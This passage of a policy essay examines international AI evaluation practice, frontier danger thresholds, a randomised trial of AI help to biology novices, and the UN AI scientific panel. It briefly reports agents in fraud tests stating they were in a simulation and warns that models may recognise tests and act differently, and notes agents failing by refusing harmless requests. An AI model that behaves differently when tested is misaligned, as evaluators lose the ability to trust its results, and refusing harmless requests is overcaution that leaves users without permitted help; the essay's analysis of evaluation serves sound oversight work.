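The definition of a pass also affected the results. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request and, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. An agent that could not use the tools might therefore receive a low safety score without doing any harm. Some governments would count refusals of harmless requests as failures, as China's standard does above a certain rate, while others might prefer an agent that refuses too often.

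### What the members agreed to recommend

The Network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document covers tests that software can grade. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is meant for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test other companies' models.

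Much of the advice addresses problems that the exercises revealed. Evaluators should define what they are measuring, and why, before they begin. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from a separate set they have not looked at, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the test and overestimate the model. They should score every model by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts to each model to measure its best performance. They should also check automated graders against human judgement on a sample, keep complete logs and report how uncertain their results are. A laboratory in Beijing could follow this advice without accepting another country's politics.

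The members reached this agreement partly by limiting what it covers. The document explains how to produce a score but not how to interpret it. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. A government worried about biological weapons would want the last kind of study, since a model can score well on a biology exam without being much use to a novice in a laboratory.

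Even within these limits, the members had not settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. UK AISI reports that the French institute has since suggested that evaluators start from the decision the results will inform and ask which results would change it. This is sensible advice, but governments facing different decisions would then run different tests.

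UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the members' discussions in February 2026. They agreed on eight principles, including that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Another question they left open was whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Countries can share a score more easily without one, but they then learn little from it about danger. To write a risk model, evaluators have to decide which harm they are worried about and who might cause it.

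### Choices inside a hacking test

Even capture-the-flag tasks involve such decisions. As part of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two collections of these tasks, Intercode and the harder Cybench. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Changing the prompts or removing a tool made no significant difference, and a setting that controls randomness affected only one of the models. The choice of tasks mattered far more than anything else the testers varied. This is reassuring for laboratories that want to reproduce each other's results, but someone still has to decide which collection better represents a real attack.

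Testers must also decide how much text a model may process while attempting a task. Doubling this budget made almost no difference to the better model's success on Cybench, but later British research, which the best practice document cites, found that larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. The right budget depends on the attacker the testers have in mind, since a foreign intelligence service can spend much more than a teenager.

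The testers then have to define success. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, and on 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks one of the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, its average score is 10 per cent, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 per cent. A company that wants a reliable assistant should look at the average score, while a government that fears a patient attacker should look at the chance of at least one success. The best practice document recommends average results for assessing typical performance and worst-case results for assessing risk.

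Evaluators can be open about all three choices by publishing scores for several task collections, budgets and definitions of success. Governments with different fears can then use the scores that matter to them and set their own limits. This is much harder when graders judge whether an answer is harmful, because testers can't adjust a grader's view of privacy or politeness like a software setting. Testers could publish every answer so that other countries can regrade it by their own criteria, but that would be unwise if the answers explain how to make a weapon.

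The ease of grading hacking tests also has a drawback. The best practice document warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score, even if it is only a rough substitute for what they care about. An international programme that ran only uncontroversial tests could produce plenty of evidence about hacking but very little about manipulation or fraud.

### What makes an evaluator credible?

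Few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model, so most have to trust whoever ran it. Sometimes government bodies run the tests, as when US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Increasingly, private organisations do. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' methods and independence.

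In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no ties to the company through ownership, significant side business or conditional payment. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, and should be able to publish their methods and findings after a time-limited check for sensitive details. They should also be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if the results are unwelcome.

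Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work from such arrangements, but the conditions are still reasonable. The demand for independence resembles the WTO ruling that two members of JECFA should not have judged a challenge to their own committee's work. The joint exercises support the demand for several evaluators, since Singapore found the fault in its maths test only by comparing its work with that of two other institutes.

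The exercises also show why the last condition is not enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access to AI companies produces useful results. The three institutes in the pilot had complete access to an open model and still got a wrong score at first. In the hacking exercise, one Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Some agents' output in the fraud tests stated that they were in a simulation, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The best practice document adds that a model may recognise a test without its output showing this, and nobody yet knows how to measure this reliably.

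The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from companies, but national institutes also need independence from their governments. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) says that the American testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinated tests, but they will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Governments outside the alliance cannot check those findings, although allies have good reasons to keep them secret.

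China can therefore check some test results but not others. Its scientists can download Llama, follow the published method and see whether they reproduce the American or the British score. If the Network's members announced that an unreleased model could help to build a weapon, and kept the questions and answers secret, Chinese officials would have to trust ten governments that had not included them.

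## Danger thresholds for frontier AI models

A danger threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards. Joint tests can measure how well a model hacks or how much it knows about viruses, but somebody still has to decide which results call for those safeguards. Developers have written most of the thresholds for their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

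### From a test score to a safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done using the tools of 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. One way a model can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

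Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed such a line, so OpenAI's staff test the model with sets of biology questions, sometimes study how much it helps human volunteers, and write a report. An internal safety group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical needs them during development too.

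The scores are evidence, but deciding how much help is "meaningful" and when safeguards are "sufficient" is partly a value judgement. So is defining severe harm. OpenAI's framework defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law later in 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. If a model helped someone kill 500 people in one incident, the harm would exceed California's threshold but fall below OpenAI's. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is defensible because holding back alone may protect nobody, but it makes the safeguards depend partly on what other companies do.

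A company can also act on a threshold before it knows a model has crossed it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies took the precautionary view that unnecessary safeguards were a smaller mistake than missing ones.

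### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a regulator inspect such thresholds. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

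For each risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company then describes and justifies how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

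CIO Dive reports that OpenAI has published a framework that responds to the California law and also cites the European code. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the framework as a public document covering risk assessment, security controls and incident response, among other duties.

This approach comes close to neutrality in the second sense, where drafters state their value choices openly. A reader who disagrees with a company's tiers can at least find them and read the reasons. But in food safety a government chooses the level of protection, while under the code the company that hopes to sell the model chooses first. The EU's AI Office can question that choice, demand information and, in serious cases, restrict the model. However, the office has no agreed figure to compare the choice with, so it has to argue about whether the company's reasons are good enough.

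### Thresholds that anyone can count

Regulators could avoid some of this vagueness by setting a limit on the computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and finds that most use such a limit. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and chips come from a few suppliers and are easier to track than a model's skills.

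Regulators can agree to measure the computation used to train a model and still disagree about the limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposals would start oversight at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. One of them would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is only 2.5 times the level that brings extra duties in the EU. These limits also go out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Two researchers quoted in the review thought regulators might have to revise them every couple of months.

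### Would a number settle it?

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have used limits on risk for decades, such as a maximum probability of a disaster per year. Two neighbouring countries with similar industries set very different limits, even though a limit of this kind looks more objective than "meaningful assistance".

The Dutch guide value for an accident that kills N or more people is 0.001/N² a year. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It gave only that point. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the British limit is 0.01/N a year.

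| People killed in one accident (at least) | Dutch guide value, per year | British limit extended in proportion, per year | British figure divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The gap widens because the Dutch formula squares the number of deaths. When deaths rise tenfold, the accident frequency allowed under the extended British limit falls to a tenth, which treats each death alike. Under the Dutch value it falls to a hundredth, because the Dutch regarded one disaster that kills 1,000 people as worse than ten accidents that kill 100 each. Many people share that view because a large disaster can destroy a whole community. Many others think each death counts the same however many people die at once, and engineers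 cannot settle the disagreement by studying the plant.

The two figures also have different legal roles, so they differ less in practice than the table suggests. The Dutch value was a guide for planning decisions, and a local authority could approve a project that exceeded it if the authority justified its decision. The British figure marks the point beyond which a risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A British operator below that point must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and much of the risk reduction comes from this duty.

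For AI the choice of formula would matter even more, because the feared accidents are larger. Neither country intended its formula for an event that kills a million people, but if both were applied to one, the British limit would be one in 100 million a year and the Dutch limit one in a million billion. Nobody can estimate the risk from a language model nearly that precisely. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, therefore recommends that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

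### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice, which a written exam measures poorly. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggested starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial, and working backwards to a practical test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author) reports a trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants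 got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Scientists use this type of virus to deliver genes, and it does not cause disease.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
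|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

AI therefore made no significant difference to the main outcome. But so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect even a large one. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had at best about a 40 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

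Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that it helped at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is consistent with the AI group getting further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

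### Two readings of "no significant difference"

A regulator who restricts a model only on proof that it is dangerous can reasonably feel reassured by the trial, which offers no such proof. People with eight weeks, a full laboratory and the best models of the day did no better at the whole sequence than people with a search engine.

Another regulator permits a model only on proof that it is safe enough. This regulator has to decide the largest increase in a novice's chance of success from using AI that it would tolerate. The top of the trial's interval is 2.62, so the trial is sufficient proof if the regulator would tolerate a tripling, but not if it would tolerate only a doubling. Both regulators are using the statistics correctly, and the choice between a doubling and a tripling is as much a value judgement as the choice of who must prove what.

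Treaty proposals differ in the same way. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Britain's AI institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so a government that required proof of safety might have to refuse every frontier model.

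The trial also measured a ratio, which must be multiplied by the risk that existed before AI to give an actual risk. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI the chance of a novice causing an outbreak that kills 1,000 people is one in a million a year. Multiplying that chance by the trial's ratio of 1.4 adds about four in ten million, which is far below the extended British limit of one in 100,000 but about 400 times the Dutch value. Even at 2.62, the top of the trial's range, the added risk stays below the British limit, while any increase of more than 0.1% would exceed the Dutch value. In this example, the choice of limit matters more than all the uncertainty in the trial. If the starting risk were one in a thousand, the added risk would exceed both limits, but the starting risk depends partly on how many people want to start an outbreak, which no laboratory can measure.

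The models in the trial are also a year and a half old, so reassuring results about them are only weak evidence that newer models are safe. Because such a trial takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse, developers will always have replaced the models by the time the results are ready.

### How much evidence should a government wait for?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that any approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" measures should meet a high standard of evidence. It called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. The biology trial is research of this kind, since it compared AI with an ordinary internet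 connection.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answered that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch. Much AI research also comes from firms that regulation would affect. The paper adds that five of Bommasani's co-authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to companies that their article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to read an argument closely, but they don't refute it.

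They compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which demanded certainty in order to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives but a weaker guide to the science. By 1965, the period they cite, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that language models help amateurs make weapons, and the trial's wide interval reflects real uncertainty rather than doubt created by industry.

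The paper's best argument is for rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for incident reports or outside testing. A government that refuses to impose these rules until someone has proved the danger may never learn whether the danger exists. The paper lists 15 aims of this kind for regulators. Such rules restrict companies much less than a ban would, so a modest suspicion can justify them.

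The two sides largely agreed on this point from the start, since Bommasani and colleagues had also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Their positions later moved closer. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report concluded in June 2025 that evidence should include modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as past harm, and it used the tobacco industry as one of its own case studies. Three of the report's leaders then wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with Bommasani and others. Their article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

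Whether to take expensive measures, such as halting a model, on thin evidence remains unsettled. Bommasani's principle that costly policies need strong evidence makes sense, because a false alarm does more damage when the policy is expensive. But the principle leaves out missed harms, and a government should demand less evidence when missing a harm would do more damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, raise a deeper objection. They think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If they are right, regulators cannot apply a numerical limit like the Dutch one to that danger. Regulators could still choose to be cautious without a probability, but WTO law, for one, has not allowed caution without an assessment to support it.

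*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that scientists settle more of these questions among themselves, through one of the field's largest research conferences. Casper and colleagues had cited NeurIPS as an example of industry influence, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there in 2023.

### What governments and companies have agreed

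No international agreement on frontier AI names an acceptable level of risk. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies each promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. The three most prominent texts of autumn 2026 go further on testing and reporting, but none sets that threshold.

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards. It also proposes that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but it does not specify the thresholds.

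Counts of the signatories differ. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, two of them Finnish, and the president of the European Commission. A Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The statement was open to new signatures, so a late signatory could explain the difference. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the governments of the two leading AI powers had not endorsed even the idea of a shared threshold.

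OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the same day. It wants the United States to lead work on standards for frontier models and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that national AI institutes would contribute, with the American centre, CAISI, in a leading role. The standards would cover how to measure self-improvement, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify incidents by severity. They would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. Curi (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that they would apply to incidents in testing as well as in real use.

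OpenAI says that the standards should not favour any company, country or business model. A Chinese official might doubt that a process led by the American government, at an American company's suggestion, would be neutral. OpenAI also compares its plan with aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. Aviation regulators agreed that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They had a long record of accidents to calibrate this limit, and every country wants its passengers to land safely. Frontier AI has no such record, and governments disagree about what they would give up for safety.

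Twelve days earlier, Lehane had asked governments for "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, and had promised that OpenAI would slow or stop if continuing posed an "unacceptable safety risk". Lehane gave no figure for either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits are a different kind of threshold because they would protect human control as well as prevent accidents. People happy to be ruled by a more capable machine could reject them without disputing any fact about safety.

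Someone also has to enforce a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that under the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the evaluator cannot block a model's deployment.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November is the only one of the three texts that both governments and companies signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The French presidency titles the same document *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The United States and China again did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

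The signatories promise a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training, and to "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under that wording, each country can still choose its own level of protection, as it does in food safety, so a company may face nine different standards or none. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. The criticism is fair about limits, because a developer could keep its promise to build a shutdown mechanism without ever reaching an agreed point at which it had to use it.

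## The United Nations AI panel and the question of who judges the science

Governments that agreed on a danger threshold would still need someone they all trusted to judge how close AI had come to it. Two groups of scientists now do part of that job. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both review the evidence and leave policy to governments, so each depends on governments accepting it as a fair judge.

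### A report that recommends nothing

The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, asked for a shared review of the science. The first full edition of this review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The contributors admitted that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chaired this edition and the next.

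The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one. The nominees gave only technical feedback, while Bengio and the other experts had full discretion over the content. They endorsed no policy or regulatory approach. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that the secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute, so the same government commissions the report and provides its staff.

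The experts made no recommendations, which made their work easier to accept for governments with very different AI policies. But they still had to decide which harms to cover and what counts as a way to reduce them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises how the first edition handled both decisions. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between machines, people and rules.

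Dobbe's main complaint is that the 2025 edition confuses safety with reliability. Its glossary defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and most of the remedies it covers are changes to the model or the software around it. But a reliable component can still do harm. Facial recognition that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than an error-prone version if a government wants to use it to persecute a minority. Pilots can also fly safely with weather forecasts that are often wrong, because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, nobody can call a model safe without knowing who will use it and how.

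The criticism is more convincing about remedies than about harms. By Dobbe's own summary, the 2025 edition covered jobs, market concentration, privacy, copyright and the environment, and few of those problems are model failures. But the definition of safety affects who has to act. The developer can provide safety if it is a property of the model, but if it also depends on how a police force uses the model, the remedies include training, limits on use and outright bans. Governments disagree about those far more than they do about software filters.

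Dobbe also points out that the contributors did not explain how they chose and negotiated their list of risks. This is a serious gap for readers with different values, who cannot see what the experts considered but left out. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is harder to accept, since the example of the pilots suggests people can build a safe system around a fallible part.

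### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The General Assembly created the UN AI panel by consensus in August 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. Each year the panel must give the Dialogue an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research. The assessment should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Military AI is outside the panel's remit, so governments excluded a large class of possible harms before the panel examined any evidence.

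According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call to join the panel, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. The UN considered expertise, discipline, region, sex and governments' nominations, and allowed no country more than two members. China and the United States have two each. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. At their first meeting, in March 2026, they elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

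The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

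The panel has no power to regulate anything, so that part of the objection seems premature. But governments could also ignore Codex standards until the SPS Agreement made them a benchmark in trade disputes, so a government that fears something similar for AI has a reason to object early. The rest of the American objection concerns who has the authority to judge, and the panel cannot answer it by doing better science.

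The other speakers welcomed the panel but wanted different things from it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked that these countries be fairly included in AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat as a "core issue" capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and others, stressed scientific excellence and independence. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, citing links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

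Britain made the most practical request, which was for the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Governments with opposite views on AI could all use such rules to check the panel's work. China's request is just as legitimate, but it concerns what the panel should study. Forty people with a year to write a report must leave something out, and they can't determine by experiment whether poor countries' access to AI matters more than the risk of losing control of it.

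### Should governments approve the summary?

The UN AI panel works quite differently from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a well-known model the UN already had. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists there to defend the evidence.

| | Climate panel | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
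| Who chooses the questions | Governments help to define them | The panel, within the General Assembly's mandate |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel alone |
| Time for one assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Who sets the rules of procedure | A plenary of member governments | The founding resolution does not specify |

Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives a participant's account of how this came about in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they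 settled for a vague resolution.

A government that has approved every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it as the work of foreigners, and the AI panel gives up that advantage. But line-by-line approval also lets governments hold out for softer wording, and Oweke notes that this approval has become harder for the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. Speed matters too, because an AI assessment that took seven years would describe models that hardly anyone still used. The panel could perhaps ask governments to approve a few pages each year, but the United States might refuse to take part even in that.

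The negotiators found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. People who build frontier models know things that outsiders don't, so excluding them all would weaken the panel. A narrower safeguard could follow the beef hormone ruling, in which the WTO's judges objected only to experts judging a challenge to their own work. The four members could explain how companies test models and leave the passages about their employers to others. The UN's published safeguards mention disclosure but do not specify when a member must step aside.

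The panel may also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports, and Oweke says the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The first, on AI agents and the loss of human control, came out in September 2026 as an advance unedited version, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Governments will want briefs most urgently right after an event, when the evidence is likely to be most limited and careful review most useful.

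### The first assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
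- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

It represents the members' "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect each member to endorse every point.

Some passages should be useful to governments with quite different aims. On jobs, for example, the panel cites American research in which relative employment fell by roughly 15 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It compares this with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and treats the contrast as evidence that institutions matter. The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI raises the risk that private groups will make biological weapons.

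Elsewhere the panel comes close to prescribing policy. It describes a move from moderating content to governing the design of whole systems as "the most urgent governance shift required". It assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and later calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. Both views of the UN may be right, but the panel offers the first as a premise and, because the UN created it, is badly placed to judge the second. An American official who thinks the UN has overreached would find no evidence in these passages to change that view.

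The panel also depends on existing research. It acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich countries and English-language settings, and that economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. Choosing members from every region helps the panel notice these gaps, but it doesn't produce the missing studies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praises the report for the high degree of consensus that experts from different countries reached so quickly. That consensus is valuable, but on many questions it is based on research done in a few places.

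### Is "too late" a finding?

The panel's central policy warning is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel calls this an evidence dilemma. In response to this dilemma, Guterres told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Part of the warning is an ordinary finding that evidence about AI arrives late, as it did in the biology trial with 153 novices. The claim that it may arrive *too* late is a forecast, which depends on whether and how soon AI will cause irreversible harm. The panel gives no probability and says only "might". Guterres's advice is a judgement about precaution, because it also depends on how bad a missed harm would be compared with a false alarm.

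Adding one term, q, to the first section's formula can separate these parts. This term is the probability that a harmful product's damage becomes irreversible before good evidence arrives. If the evidence comes in time, the regulator decides correctly and loses nothing by waiting. The expected loss from waiting is then pqM instead of pM, while the expected loss from restricting now is still (1 − p)F. The table uses the earlier figure of 5 per cent for p.

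| q | Waiting, if M = 10F | Waiting, if M = 100F | Restricting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05F | 0.5F | 0.95F |
| 50% | 0.25F | 2.5F | 0.95F |
| 100% | 0.5F | 5F | 0.95F |

The panel's warning is about q. The regulator who thinks a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should act once q rises above 19 per cent, so better evidence about timing would help that regulator decide. The regulator who puts the ratio at 10 should wait even if q is 100 per cent, and can therefore accept all the panel's findings about timing and still reject Guterres's advice.

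The calculation favors early action by assuming that a restriction prevents the harm, which a bad rule may not do. But it also makes early action look worse by treating every early measure as equally burdensome, and even the second regulator might accept a light one, such as incident reporting. "Do not wait" is therefore more persuasive as advice to start collecting evidence than as advice to halt a technology.

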